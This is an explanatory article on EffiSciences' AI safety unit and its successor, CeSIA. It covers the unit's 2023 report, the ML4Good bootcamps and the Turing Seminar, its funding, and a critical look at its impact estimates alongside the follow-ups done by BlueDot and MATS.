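# EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit: the 2023 Post, Its Programmes and Plans, and the Path to CeSIA

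## What EffiSciences was and what its 2023 post said

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes technical research, such as interpretability (the attempt to understand what goes on inside a neural network), and governance work on laws, standards and company policies. The *AI safety* entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, defines the field more loosely as the study of ways to reduce the risks that AI poses. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

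Field-building is work that brings people and institutions into a field, such as persuading a university to offer a course on interpretability. It is distinct from doing the field's research. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* entry covers anything aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community".

EffiSciences, a French non-profit, started in January 2022 to direct scientific research towards the most pressing problems of the century. One of its founders, who writes on the EA Forum as jeremy a, describes its work as "building talent pipelines and promoting mission-driven research in France". By mid-2023 it had about 20 volunteers and 4 employees working across AI safety, biological risks and climate change. *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* (Dana, Ségerie and Berthet, 2023) covers only the AI safety work. In 2024 EffiSciences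 set up CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, to continue that work.

### Early funding

The grants on record came from funders close to effective altruism. In January 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $9,600 for programmes that encourage students to research existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. It described EffiSciences as a "university student group", a more modest description than EffiSciences gave of itself. The grant would have covered about ten places at the unit's bootcamp, which cost roughly €900 per participant.

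The evidence for two larger grants is thinner. A third-party aggregator lists $135,000 from the FTX Future Fund in April 2022, three months after EffiSciences began. The Future Fund was part of the FTX Foundation, whose money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund's staff wanted to spend 2022 testing ways of giving that could grow quickly, and a grant to such a new organisation would fit that plan. The exchange collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy's second grant, of $205,000, dates from July 2023, a month after the post, in which the authors said they were fundraising. If both figures are right, the three grants total about $350,000 over the organisation's first nineteen months. It is unclear how much of that went to AI safety, since EffiSciences had two other subjects to fund.

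### The post and its authors

Léo Dana, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Florent Berthet published the post on 30 June 2023, with help from five colleagues. It appeared on LessWrong, a community site for writing about reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for more technical work. Berthet was then executive director of EffiSciences and had earlier co-founded and run EA France, according to a short biography on the funding platform Manifund. Ségerie headed the AI safety unit from 2022 to 2024, according to *CV Segerie 2026* (Segerie, 2026).

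Readers' votes gave the post a score of 69, a sign of goodwill from people who already cared about the subject and could vote without checking any figures. The EA Forum's index for 25–30 June 2023, where the latest entry is Englander's *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* (2023), lists a notice for a German version of the unit's bootcamp but not the post. Any version posted there would have appeared later.

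Most of the post reports on a year of recruiting and training students, with advice for anyone who wants to do the same elsewhere. The last part is a roadmap for the following year. Research topics come up only because the unit taught them or because the authors wanted to draw students towards them. Dana and colleagues wrote for other field-builders, and offered to share teachers, notebooks and logistical advice with them.

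They were also assessing their own work while looking for funding, which is a reason to read the successes they reported with some care. But they also volunteered several failures. Their self-study groups soon stopped meeting, and they judged that their hackathons had taken too much time and money for the results.

Some names recur throughout the post:

- **ENS** stands for *école normale supérieure*, the name of several small and highly selective French institutions that train researchers and teachers. The unit taught at two of them, one at rue d'Ulm in Paris and one at Paris-Saclay, south of the city.
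- **MVA** (Mathematics, Vision, Learning) is a master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay. Ségerie took the degree in 2020–2021 and came back to teach AI safety on it. Dana and colleagues call it the most prestigious AI programme in France and expect many of its students to become top researchers.
- **AGISF**, or AGI Safety Fundamentals, is an introductory reading course from which the unit drew its syllabus. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do.
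- **MLAB** is a machine learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in Berkeley. Segerie worked there as a teaching assistant, and the unit modelled the technical part of its own bootcamp on it.
- **MATS**, which the post calls SERI MATS, is a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.

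So the unit took its teaching material largely from the English-speaking world and found its students in France. It was harder to find places for those students to go afterwards.

### Two goals

The unit's first goal was to teach and orient talented people and help them enter AI safety. Dana and colleagues argued that France, like other European countries, had untapped potential because most of its best students had not yet heard of the most dangerous risks from AI. On this view, an hour of outreach in Paris should bring in more new people than an hour at a university where an AI safety group has been active for years. The argument depends on good students staying out of the field because they haven't heard of these risks. More outreach won't persuade students who already know the case and find it weak, and those who accept it may still find nowhere to work.

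The second goal was to promote AI safety research among French students and within French academia. The precedent was AI ethics, which already had academic approval, so a professor could easily teach it and find support for research on it. The unit believed that the most scientifically grounded part of AI safety could win the same standing. Young researchers would no longer have to choose between an academic career and AI safety, which would make the field easier to enter.

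The precedent is encouraging up to a point, because it shows that universities will make room for work on the harms of AI. But interpretability fits academic habits well, since one student can run an experiment and another can repeat it. Arguments about how future systems might escape human control fit less easily, and they are the reason the unit existed. The unit's accredited course, the Turing Seminar, taught both, starting with the current abilities of AI systems, then covering threat models (accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe), and ending with interpretability. Three courses of this kind ran in the first year, and Dana and colleagues took them as proof that such topics were mature enough to teach.

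Permission to teach is easier to get than a research position. The 2023 post suggests that a couple of emails may be enough to find out whether a university would host a course. A research position needs a budget and a hiring committee, and in June 2023 positions in French public institutions were still an item on the unit's roadmap. The post also describes AI safety and AI ethics as overlapping and complementary. Its authors did not want the two fields to become rivals, and they hoped to meet established researchers who might shift their existing agendas towards safety.

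### The ExTRA pipeline

Dana and colleagues expected this work to have an impact through what they called the ExTRA pipeline, named after its four steps: Exposure, Technical upskilling, Research and Alignment.

1. **Exposure.** A student meets the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous and that people work on the problem. Introductory talks and one-day courses did this job.
2. **Technical upskilling.** The student learns enough machine learning to take part. At the bootcamp, participants went from the basics of PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, to building a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.
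3. **Research.** The student does some actual work in the field, usually first as an intern under someone more experienced.
4. **Alignment.** The work helps to make AI systems safe in practice. The authors say little about this step, beyond the remark that its final stages include promoting concrete measures in AI governance.

In its first year, the unit worked mainly on exposure and technical upskilling. It had one research intern and wanted to influence research more by taking on more interns and opening research positions. It meant to leave the final steps to other organisations.

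That division of labour is slightly at odds with the roadmap, where the authors also planned to put more resources into AI governance in the coming year. The two can be reconciled by distinguishing training people for governance work from lobbying for particular measures, since most of the plans were for training days, outreach to schools of political science, and governance projects at the end of bootcamps. But the authors also said they wanted to help bridge the gap between AI safety research and policy-making, which is hard to do for long without taking a view on policy.

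The authors concluded that "kickstarting" students mattered at least as much as teaching them, whereas a pipeline suggests steady progress driven mainly by teaching. By kickstarting, they meant the moment when a student realises that useful work in AI safety is possible within two years, and not only after a long apprenticeship. They therefore kept their bootcamp to ten days and relied on later study groups and hackathons to teach the remaining skills.

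### Trained students with nowhere to go

Students had trouble moving from upskilling to research. Dana and colleagues wrote that existing routes into the field were "clogged" and that many of the students they had trained could not find a first internship or programme. Many of the strong students in the Turing Seminar wanted internships in France but found none related to AI safety, so they had little reason to continue with the subject.

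The numbers make this plausible. Longterm Wiki, an aggregator whose figures are best taken as rough, lists MATS cohorts at 30 to 50 people, chosen from applicants in many countries. EffiSciences alone reached about 700 students in a year.

The post therefore gave field-builders two pieces of advice. The first was to "optimize for a very small number of people", because only extremely motivated and talented people would get past so many obstacles. According to the post, these people could be recognised in advance because they were exceptionally bright, exceptionally motivated, or both. The second was to create their own pipelines. EffiSciences was working on a programme of internships in France, with grants if it could find the money.

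A hypothetical case shows why aiming at a few exceptional students and creating new internships belong together. Suppose a research programme has 40 places and always fills them. If a French group trains ten extra applicants and three get in, they displace three others, so the field gains only the difference in ability between those two groups of three. That difference is small if the newcomers are merely good but may be large if they are exceptional, which is the reason to aim at a few. New internships add places, so a good student who is not exceptional can also add to the field. How much new places help depends on whether there are mentors for them, and mentors were scarce for the same reason that internships were.

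The authors also advised field-builders to keep raising their own technical level, since people listen more to someone with strong skills. After an event, field-builders should give newcomers a small project rather than vague further study. They should start from what already interests a student and connect it to AI safety. They should also tell the truth and admit their uncertainties, which the authors thought pays off in the long run.

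### Hundreds of students, a handful of recruits

EffiSciences advised others to aim at a very small number of people, yet it had spent the year addressing hundreds. One explanation is that wide outreach helps find those few. An organiser can only recognise an exceptional student after meeting them, and Dana and colleagues described their one-day courses as a good filter for the bootcamp. Another explanation is reputation. They thought their hackathons and talks had made EffiSciences known to French institutions, which could make later events easier to arrange, whatever the effect on attendees.

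The broadest events, however, were a poor way to find the right people. About 250 students heard the talks and about ten were still in contact, and the 2023 post concluded that engaging people seems to need one-to-one conversation. If the right people stand out beforehand, an organiser might do better to approach them directly, or to advertise a demanding programme and read the applications. The unit was already moving in this direction with its bootcamps, which it had begun to aim at international candidates.

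The claim that they stand out is uncertain. It rests on one year's experience, and Dana and colleagues record no guesses made before an event and checked afterwards. In hindsight, the people who stayed will tend to look as if they were always going to stay. A group that selects strongly for brilliance may also miss people who would have been useful as teachers, organisers or policy staff, although the authors counted such work when they tallied the people they had engaged.

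Field-builders were still arguing over that last point three years later. The EA Forum lists a post from August 2025 whose title calls the talent pipeline "over-optimised for researchers", and another from April 2026 that places the biggest gap among generalists. Ségerie's own focus had shifted to policy. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, published in July 2026, Ségerie (2026) argued that good practices for reducing the risk already exist but go unused because most of the people who shape AI policy do not believe there is a problem. This does not contradict the 2023 post, which was about what kept trained students out of research. But a group that accepted the later argument would have reason to spend less time on students and more on officials.

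## How the bootcamp, the university course and the smaller events were run

The unit's main programme was ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good), a residential bootcamp that it ran twice in France in its first year. It also taught the Turing Seminar and tried several smaller formats, with mixed results.

### ML4Good in its first year

For each camp, the organisers rented a lodge in the countryside and brought together 16 to 20 trainees and two teachers for ten days. Technical sessions took up about seven hours a day at first. In the evenings, trainees heard a summary of the AGISF reading course, talks on the AI safety literature and presentations by machine learning researchers. Towards the end, they spent less time programming and more on reading and small projects.

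jtv199's *ai-safety-ml4g*, a copy of an early curriculum on the code-sharing site GitHub, gives the order of the first week:

1. PyTorch and convolutional networks, a type of network that works well on images
2. Interpretability and optimisation
3. The architecture of the transformer
4. Experiments on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019
5. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards
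6. Theoretical interpretability
7. A review of AI safety

This was a fast start for a programme aimed at beginners in machine learning. Trainees who had never built a neural network began studying transformers on the third day, and anyone who fell behind before then had little time to catch up.

Dana and colleagues made the camp shorter than MLAB, the bootcamp it was based on, because they cared more about getting people started than about teaching them a lot of machine learning. The shorter camp was also much cheaper. They thought it could help people going into governance as well as researchers, since they could learn how the models they hoped to regulate worked. The main drawback was the amount of work each camp required before and during its ten days.

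The value of a short camp depends partly on what happens afterwards. The unit's first study groups, made up mostly of ML4Good alumni, soon fell apart. Later camps included more of the follow-up in the programme. Participants discussed their careers one-to-one and committed to specific next steps before they went home.

### How the camp had changed by 2026

The ten-day format lasted until the spring of 2025. For its camps that May and June, ML4Good (2025) still promised that participants would build GPT-2 from scratch. They would also run reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model. The programme now included workshops on corporate and international governance, an afternoon of literature review and a final project of two and a half days.

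By September 2025 the camp had been shortened to eight days. ML4Good (2026) advertised four camps in Britain and France for that September and October, with about 20 places in each. Two were on a technical track, for people with some technical background who wanted jobs that require it. The other two were on a governance and strategy track, which also covered operations, media work and field-building. Teaching, meals and accommodation were free. Participants paid for their own travel, with some help available for those who needed it.

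The first governance camp was scheduled for July 2025 in France, with Ségerie among the instructors. Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time staff, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that about 40% of the curriculum came from the technical course. The rest was to include the history of the EU AI Act, approaches to governance around the world, and workshops on how to talk to lawmakers and the public.

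Selection had also become more elaborate. A typical round drew 130 to 150 applications, and the staff interviewed about 40 people and chose about 20. A written form had once been enough, but language models had made it harder to tell whether an applicant's enthusiasm was real. Interviews lasted about 15 minutes, with three or four questions. Oliveira cared most about candidates' motivation and plans, and less about their technical background. The staff read every application themselves and did not use AI to sort them.

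It is harder to improvise a convincing plan in an interview than to paste one into a form, although 15 minutes is short and candidates can rehearse with the same language model that wrote their application. Forty such interviews take only about ten hours, which seems reasonable when a single place costs over a thousand euros.

Successful applicants agreed to spend 10 to 20 hours preparing and to fill in surveys after the camp to help ML4Good measure its impact.

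The first camps drew mainly on students, but by 2025 ML4Good was also looking for people with work experience. Oliveira said the board expected advanced AI to arrive sooner than it had previously thought, so it wanted people who could contribute without first going through several fellowships. Professionals were also easier to place, Oliveira said, particularly in jobs outside academia. Recruiting them partly addresses the problem of 2023, when the unit's students competed for a handful of internships, because an experienced lawyer or engineer may not need an internship.

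In 2026 ML4Good asked applicants to have already taken a first step, such as an online course, a university group's events or extensive reading. These applicants are more likely to make use of the camp, but some of them would have entered the field without it. The original camps had tried to get people started. A camp for people who have already started can still save them time or steer them towards a better job, but that is a smaller change and harder to detect.

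### Costs, funding and expansion

Oliveira put the average budget at about €30,000 per camp. Her examples of a cheap and an expensive camp allow a comparison with the first year:

| Camp | Budget | Participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| French camps, first year | about €16,000 | 18 on average | about €900 |
| Average in 2025 | about €30,000 | about 20 | about €1,500 |
| Cheap camp, eight days | €22,000 | 20 | €1,100 |
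| Expensive camp | about €40,000 | 26 | about €1,540 |

ML4Good had planned the expensive camp for 30 people. If all 30 had come, it would have cost about €1,330 per person, so late dropouts are worth budgeting for.

The largest expense was staff, including teachers, teaching assistants and a cook. The second largest was the venue, which cost much more in Britain than in Brazil or Colombia. Some camps had four assistants and others had two. Oliveira thought that two experienced assistants could look after 20 people but that two new ones would struggle. Every camp also had at least one lead teacher, and sometimes a second who was learning to take over the role.

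Oliveira guessed that the early camps had cost more because the organisers planned them one at a time without a settled routine. The 2023 figure of €900 suggests they cost less, but Dana and colleagues did not break it down, and it may leave out much of the organisers' and teachers' time. A new group that has to pay its staff would be safer planning for €1,500, though even that may exclude the salaries of ML4Good's permanent employees.

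Open Philanthropy provided part of the money. Its *ML4Good* (2025) records a grant of £114,504 (about $140,000) in January 2025, following earlier support in May 2024. At the average budget, the 2025 grant would pay for four or five camps, and ML4Good was running twelve that year. Erasmus+, the European Commission's programme for education and training, also paid for some camps. Oliveira had no complaints about the availability of funds. Her main worry was reaching motivated people outside the circles that already knew about AI safety, which became more pressing as the number of camps grew. Running several camps at once also strained the staff of two.

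A group in Lausanne that grew out of the first French camp soon held its own, in February 2023, and EffiSciences helped three organisers, including Nia Gardner, prepare another in Germany. In late 2024 CeSIA announced that a separate organisation, with Gardner as executive director, would expand ML4Good to ten camps a year.

According to CeSIA, the July 2024 camp in Brazil led to the creation or revival of four AI safety groups in Latin America. A camp in Singapore followed in September 2025, with 14 participants from Southeast Asia, Taiwan, China and Japan. One participant, writing in *Experience Report* (2025), believed it was the first such camp in Asia.

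Counts of the camps differ. Segerie's personal website lists six early ones: three in France, two in Switzerland and one in Germany. CeSIA counted more than ten by late 2024. AI-Phi's *Are We Losing Control?* (2026), the notice for a talk that February, gives 15 in a speaker's biography, and Segerie's CV from the same year gives more than 20. If most of the twelve camps in 2025 went ahead, more than 20 is the more likely count.

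### What participants thought

Four participants' accounts from 2024 and 2025 describe what the camps were like. At the March 2024 camp, held in a Blackpool hotel that houses people working on effective altruism projects, the day ran from nine in the morning until nine at night. Participants had a lecture, then programming exercises and a discussion workshop before lunch. They worked on group projects in the afternoon and presented them after dinner. *Experience Report* says that the later sessions often became less productive, and advises keeping a day or two free after the camp to recover.

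By September the organisers had lightened the programme, and the day at the same hotel ended at half past seven. A software engineer who attended that camp wrote in *ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp Experience Report* that some technical sessions had probably been too hard for part of the group. The engineer suggested parallel lectures at two levels and some way of checking in on participants' preparatory work. In *Reflections on ML4Good*, a participant in a German camp the same year wanted more technical content and fewer feedback forms.

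Both complaints about the level may be fair, since both result from admitting a mixed group. The March camp included undergraduates, postdoctoral researchers, people with jobs in effective altruism and people who had never heard of it. The March participant valued this mix because it made disagreement easier and groupthink less likely. The two tracks of 2026 separate people by the work they want to do, so those in the technical track may still start at different levels.

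All four participants who wrote about the camp recommended it. Their accounts probably leave out the least satisfied participants, because people who enjoyed an event are more likely to write about it, and the software engineer wrote in a writing group that came out of the camp.

They are more useful for judging what eight or ten days can achieve. The participant in Germany thought that nobody would become "even remotely competent" in technical AI safety in that time, and the engineer warned that anyone already set on interpretability would spend 95% of the camp on other subjects. The Singapore participant arrived unsure about entering the field and left believing that useful work was possible without an advanced degree. This change is close to what the founders hoped for when they chose a short camp.

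### The Turing Seminar

The Turing Seminar took much less of students' time, with ten two-hour sessions. Ségerie prepared around a thousand slides for them. The last part, on interpretability, covered vision models and transformers.

Dana and colleagues said little about how they obtained accreditation, beyond their advice to send a couple of emails. The unit was unusually well placed because Ségerie had recently graduated from the MVA and AGISF provided a syllabus that others had already tested. A group without these advantages would probably have to do more to get accredited.

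The unit also worked with other researchers to offer a final assignment on AI safety in existing courses. In the MVA's course on responsible machine learning, for example, Ségerie assessed groups of students on their technical AI safety projects.

The organisers' main teaching advice was to keep even an academic course interactive. They recommended exercises at the end of each part of a lesson and, in some sessions, a ten-minute discussion among the students.

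The seminar was disappointing as a way of recruiting people. Dana and colleagues blamed this partly on the lack of relevant internships in France. Selection may also explain some of the difference from ML4Good, because someone who applies to spend ten days in a country lodge studying AI safety is already quite interested, while a student may take a two-hour class because it fits the timetable.

The unit kept the seminar because it brought credibility and good relations with the universities, which could lead to further collaboration. Two students from the first year were also due to teach it the following year. In June 2023 the organisers were already presenting themselves as the only people who had taught academic courses on AI risks in France, and they hoped this would help them appear in the media. The benefit is plausible but hard to measure. A group with only a few volunteers would need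 to decide whether academic standing would be useful to it before committing one of them to preparing and giving ten lectures.

The seminar was probably still running in early 2026. Segerie's CV from that year lists the post of head teacher at both ENS Paris-Saclay and ENS Ulm as "2022 – present". It also describes the seminar as the first university-accredited course on general-purpose AI safety in the EU. CeSIA made a similar statement about continental Europe in 2024, but put a question mark after it.

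### Training days, hackathons and talks

For people who could not commit to ten sessions, the unit compressed the seminar into a single training day with less technical detail. It held three of these days in the first year, for a total of 45 students. Each cost about €100, or roughly €7 a student, all of it for food, though the talks and workshops took time to prepare. The organisers broke up the lectures with exercises because there was so much to absorb. They liked the format and planned to hold training days regularly, partly because these helped them find candidates for ML4Good. Students who attended had shown some interest by spending a whole day on AI risk, and the teachers had several hours to get to know them.

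The unit's own hackathons were far more expensive. The first, in October 2022, drew about 150 students to work on robustness under distribution shift, or keeping an AI system reliable on data unlike its training data. AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Stuart Armstrong gave talks. The second, with the Collège de France, a research institution in Paris, was held remotely over two months and also served as an assignment for an AI course.

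The hackathons cost about €12,000 in total, which would have paid for 13 places at ML4Good. Dana and colleagues thought this was poor value, and regretted that students had spent their time on PyTorch instead of thinking about the risks of AI. The organisers would rather have held a "thinkathon", an event for discussing those risks in depth.

Hosting other people's hackathons worked better. Apart Research, an organisation that runs short research competitions in AI safety, supplied the format and paid for the food, so EffiSciences only had to book a university room. EffiSciences hosted four, on interpretability, mechanistic interpretability, verification and governance. Its teams won three prizes, but by June 2023 none had finished and published its proposal. These weekends suited students who already knew the arguments about AI safety and had some technical skill, and gave them a first experience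 of research, but they were less useful for finding new people.

Talks cost little, but the organisers had no quick way to tell whether they worked. For students, the unit adapted Shah's talks to suit beginners and held a question-and-answer session with Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Few students stayed in touch. Talks for established researchers, which had a different purpose, went better. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, and the researcher known as Davidad attracted senior academics, and some collaborations followed.

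### Study groups and the Friday meetings

The Lovelace programme was the unit's clearest failure. In November 2022 it set up four groups of five students to work on AI safety projects. Members were supposed to meet every week and hold one another to account, which would reduce the need for mentors. Dana and colleagues gave three reasons why this did not work:

- The remote groups interacted less and had trouble finding times to meet, and before long they stopped meeting.
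- Some participants lost their drive once they were on their own, and gave up for lack of time and motivation.
- The groups could ask the organisers for help, but in practice they never did, which made the other two problems worse.

The programme tried to limit the amount of mentoring and seems to have provided too little. Students who are falling behind are often the least likely to ask for help, so an open invitation to ask is a weak safeguard. For future attempts, the organisers recommended a minimum amount of work each week, weekly meetings and a session with a mentor at least every three weeks.

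They had more success with a simpler format. In the spring of 2023 they began meeting every Friday at ENS Ulm for a talk and a discussion, and people stayed afterwards to work alongside one another. Attendance grew from a couple of people to about 15 in two months. Nobody had to arrange a time, and people could miss a week without letting a group down. In late 2024 CeSIA was still holding about one small event a week, at ENS Ulm or online.

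## How the unit measured its results, and what the figures show

The unit compared activities such as talks and bootcamps using a single measure, the counterfactual full-time equivalent. This was an estimate of how much extra full-time work on AI safety people would do in the coming months because of the unit.

Suppose a camp has three participants who all end up working on AI safety. The first had no such plans and now spends half of each week on it, which adds 0.5 full-time equivalents. The second would have spent one day a week on it and now works full-time, which adds 0.8. The third had accepted a full-time internship before applying and adds nothing. The camp therefore has three engaged alumni and adds 1.3 full-time equivalents.

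Dana and colleagues credited their two French bootcamps with 7.4 full-time equivalents, or 3.7 per camp. They described this as 3.7 new people starting full-time work after each camp, which is easy to misread because the total was spread across sixteen participants. These sixteen had become "highly engaged", meaning that they were convinced of the problem and were working on it in some way. Each contributed a little under half of a full-time equivalent on average, and that work could consist of studying.

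### Who is in the totals

The unit reached 700 students in its first year, and 30 of them were already turning their careers towards AI safety research or field-building. It also counted 43 highly engaged people, whose work added up to 23 full-time equivalents.

The second pair of figures includes the unit's own founders and volunteers, because Dana and colleagues treated founding the unit as one of its activities. The two bootcamps account for 7.4 of the 23 full-time equivalents, which leaves 15.6 for everything else, including the team itself. The bootcamps and the unit's own hackathons produced 19 highly engaged people. Adding the five seminar students who wanted to learn more and the two who were going to teach the course makes 26, so at least 17 of the 43 must have come from other events or from the team.

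If the total includes the team, it counts the hours volunteers spend organising a hackathon as a result rather than as work put into it, so an event that takes more work to organise looks more successful. There is still a case for including the team. Some volunteers may have taken up AI safety only because the unit existed, and a founder who spends a year building it is certainly working on the problem. But for someone deciding whether to fund another camp, the relevant figure is the one for camps, not the total.

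### Comparing the formats

The unit's counts favour the bootcamp by a wide margin:

| Format | Participants | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML4Good, two camps | 36 | 16 highly engaged | 44% |
| Turing Seminar, three courses | 40 | 5 looking to upskill | 13% |
| Talks | 250 | about 10 still in contact | 4% |
| The unit's own hackathons | 150 | 3 highly engaged | 2% |

The results are not equivalent. A student who is "looking to upskill" has only expressed an intention, and one who is "still in contact" may only have answered an email. If all three programmes were measured by the same standard, the seminar and the talks would probably fall further behind the bootcamp.

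Dana and colleagues did not publish a cost per result, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The 36 bootcamp places cost €900 each, or €32,400 in total, which is about €2,000 per highly engaged participant and €4,400 per full-time equivalent. The hackathons cost about €12,000 and produced three highly engaged students, or about €4,000 per student.

The gap in cost is much narrower than the one in the table. A bootcamp participant was about 22 times as likely as a hackathon student to become highly engaged, but the bootcamps cost half as much per highly engaged person. The hackathon figure is also sensitive to small changes because it is based on only three people. One more would have made it €3,000, and one fewer €6,000.

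The €900 figure may not include all staff time. At the 2025 average of about €1,500 a place, the same 36 places would have cost €54,000, or roughly €3,400 per highly engaged participant and €7,300 per full-time equivalent. The hackathon budget may also omit staff time, so the bootcamp could still be cheaper. Neither calculation includes participants' own time, which was ten full days each at a camp.

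Oliveira told Gaspar that the founder had tried hackathons, talks, online courses and a bootcamp, and that the bootcamp had produced the most full-time commitment for the money. The 2023 figures also favour the bootcamp, but they don't show a large advantage per euro. They also provide little evidence about full-time commitment, since the average engaged participant was adding the equivalent of less than half a full-time worker.

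### How far to trust the estimates

The unit estimated its own effect and published the results without the individual judgements behind them. To say that a camp added 0.5 of a full-time worker, someone has to judge what a participant would have done without it. An organiser who has spent ten days watching a student become enthusiastic knows that student well, but is poorly placed to judge the camp neutrally.

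The unit also had no comparison group, and some of its motivated applicants would have entered AI safety anyway. ML4Good could now test this fairly easily. It turns down about 20 interviewees for each camp, so a year of twelve camps would leave about 240 people to compare with those who got in. Staff could check what both groups were doing two years later. The accepted group would probably do better even if the camp had no effect, because staff chose the applicants who seemed most promising, and rejection may discourage some people. The difference between the groups would therefore be a rough upper limit on the camps' effect, which the 2023 figures do not provide.

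The unit defined engagement broadly, to include studying, writing blog posts, helping to run courses, internships, attending MATS and policy work. Six months of reading count the same as six months of research at a laboratory if the hours are equal. This is reasonable for students in their first year, who ought to be studying, but it makes the total a poor guide to how much useful work the programmes produced.

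The estimate was also a forecast covering only a few months, and the collapse of the self-study groups had already shown that enthusiasm can fade quickly.

The total of 23 is also ambiguous. Dana and colleagues defined their measure as work that would not have happened without them, but they also described the 23 as the time that the 43 people spent working. If the 23 covers all their working time, the unit's own contribution was smaller than 23.

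The unit was nevertheless stricter with itself than it needed to be. It reduced its count to allow for part-time work and tried to subtract what people would have done anyway, when it could have reported only the 700 students or the 43 engaged people. It also published its failures.

Some omissions also make the results look worse than they were. The unit left out the camps it had helped other groups run abroad, the seminar's effect on its standing with universities, and the collaborations that followed its talks to researchers. The short horizon can hide successes too, because a student who finishes a degree and joins the field two years later would barely show up in figures covering the first few months.

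### What a longer follow-up looks like

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, followed up the people on its 2022 alignment course. EffiSciences drew its syllabus from a reading course in the same series. BlueDot had offered places to 342 people and judged from their application forms and CVs that 18 were already working on AI safety. In January 2024 it surveyed the alumni and looked each of them up online, which let it count people who ignored the survey. It found 123 working more or less full-time on AI safety, an increase of 105.

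BlueDot then considered how much of this was due to the course. Of the 105 people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot credited the course mainly with helping them find good roles sooner. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believed most of them would not have been in the field without the course.

The cost per person depends heavily on which of these two numbers is used. At about £440 a student, the course cost roughly £150,000, which is £1,400 for each of the 105 people or £7,500 for each of the 20. EffiSciences had to make similar judgements about its own participants, but readers cannot see how much those judgements affected the result.

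BlueDot had no comparison group either. Public interest in AI grew sharply between 2022 and 2024, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans without any course. BlueDot's method is still a clear improvement, because it recorded what people intended before they started and checked what they were doing about two years later. A new group can easily copy the first step by asking every applicant about their plans and keeping the answers.

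MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid-2024, and only 46% replied. Of those 72 people, 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or internship or independently. If none of the other alumni were, the share among all alumni was about 36%, and if all of them were, it was about 90%. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it, so 78% is probably too high.

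The MATS survey asked good questions, though its response rate was weaker. It asked alumni whether they would have produced their publications without the programme, how much sooner the publications had appeared because of it, and whether the programme had done any harm. One person replied that the experience had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. Another thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their job. EffiSciences' measure could in principle be negative for people like these, but organisers are unlikely to hear about such cases unless they ask.

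MATS also followed up the participants who continued their research in its spring 2024 extension, over a period closer to the one EffiSciences used. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. Reporting the two groups separately avoids much of the confusion over what counts as "engaged".

Organisers can also commission an outside evaluation. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, evaluated a programme that puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor. To avoid the biases of survey answers, Arb Research looked into the careers of 101 participants before and after the camp. It then assessed whether those who had become more active in AI safety research would have succeeded without the camp. The evaluation was not fully independent, because the camp's organisers commissioned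 it and Arb's directors had attended the camp. Holton and Yagudin disclosed both facts. A small organisation may struggle to find an evaluator who knows the field but has no personal ties to people in it.

Even with careful follow-up, several programmes can claim credit for the same person's career. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of AI safety fellowships, found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. A student might attend ML4Good, take a BlueDot course and then join MATS. If all three counted that student's career as a success, adding up their results would exaggerate what they achieved together.

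### Later evidence on ML4Good

The later public evidence on ML4Good's alumni consists mostly of examples. ML4Good's 2026 announcement of new camps named places where alumni had gone on to work or train, including the UK AI Safety Institute, the European Commission, MATS and the Future of Life Institute. These are good destinations for such a programme, but ML4Good had probably trained around 400 people by then, and the list does not show how many of them found such roles.

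CeSIA reported in late 2024 that participants consistently gave the camp more than nine out of ten when asked whether they would recommend it. These scores are strong evidence that people enjoyed the camp and found it worthwhile, but provide little evidence about their later careers. CeSIA also promised articles on how it evaluated its projects quantitatively and thought about what would have happened without them. ML4Good's post-camp surveys could provide some of the missing data, although Oliveira said there was little other follow-up.

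The unit's overall career figure barely changed in the year after the 2023 post. In its 2024 funding request on Manifund, CeSIA cited more than 1,000 students reached and "more than 30 people" directed towards AI safety careers, up from 700 and 30. CeSIA may have reused the old career figure, since it referred readers to the 2023 post for details. If it updated both figures, the 300 extra students led to very few extra careers. The impact page of its textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, gives figures for students, projected readers and academic sources, but not careers.

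Funders have also asked people already in the field how they got there. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving published in early 2026, describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four most important influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving supported. University groups were named most often, by 25%. Only 2% named MLAB (the bootcamp on which ML4Good was modelled) or the related bootcamp REMIX.

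A low figure for a small bootcamp does not mean it failed, because few respondents could mention a programme with only a few dozen places, however well it worked, and ML4Good was barely a year old. The survey shows how many successful people attended a programme, but an organiser needs to know how many attendees went on to succeed. The grantmaker also warned that the sample was ad hoc, that it came partly from organisations doing this kind of work, and that respondents may have had its grants in mind.

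The same essay acknowledges that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting ideas, alienating people who might have been sympathetic or giving influence to the wrong people. One reader objected that perhaps half of those who start studying AI safety in the coming year will never catch up with AI systems' own research ability. If so, hours spent training researchers are worth less than they were in 2023. The reader conceded that this argument applies much less to policy and communication. Another participant in the discussion, replying to the separate question of whether field-building is too slow if advanced AI arrives soon, said that many people do useful work within a year of getting involved.

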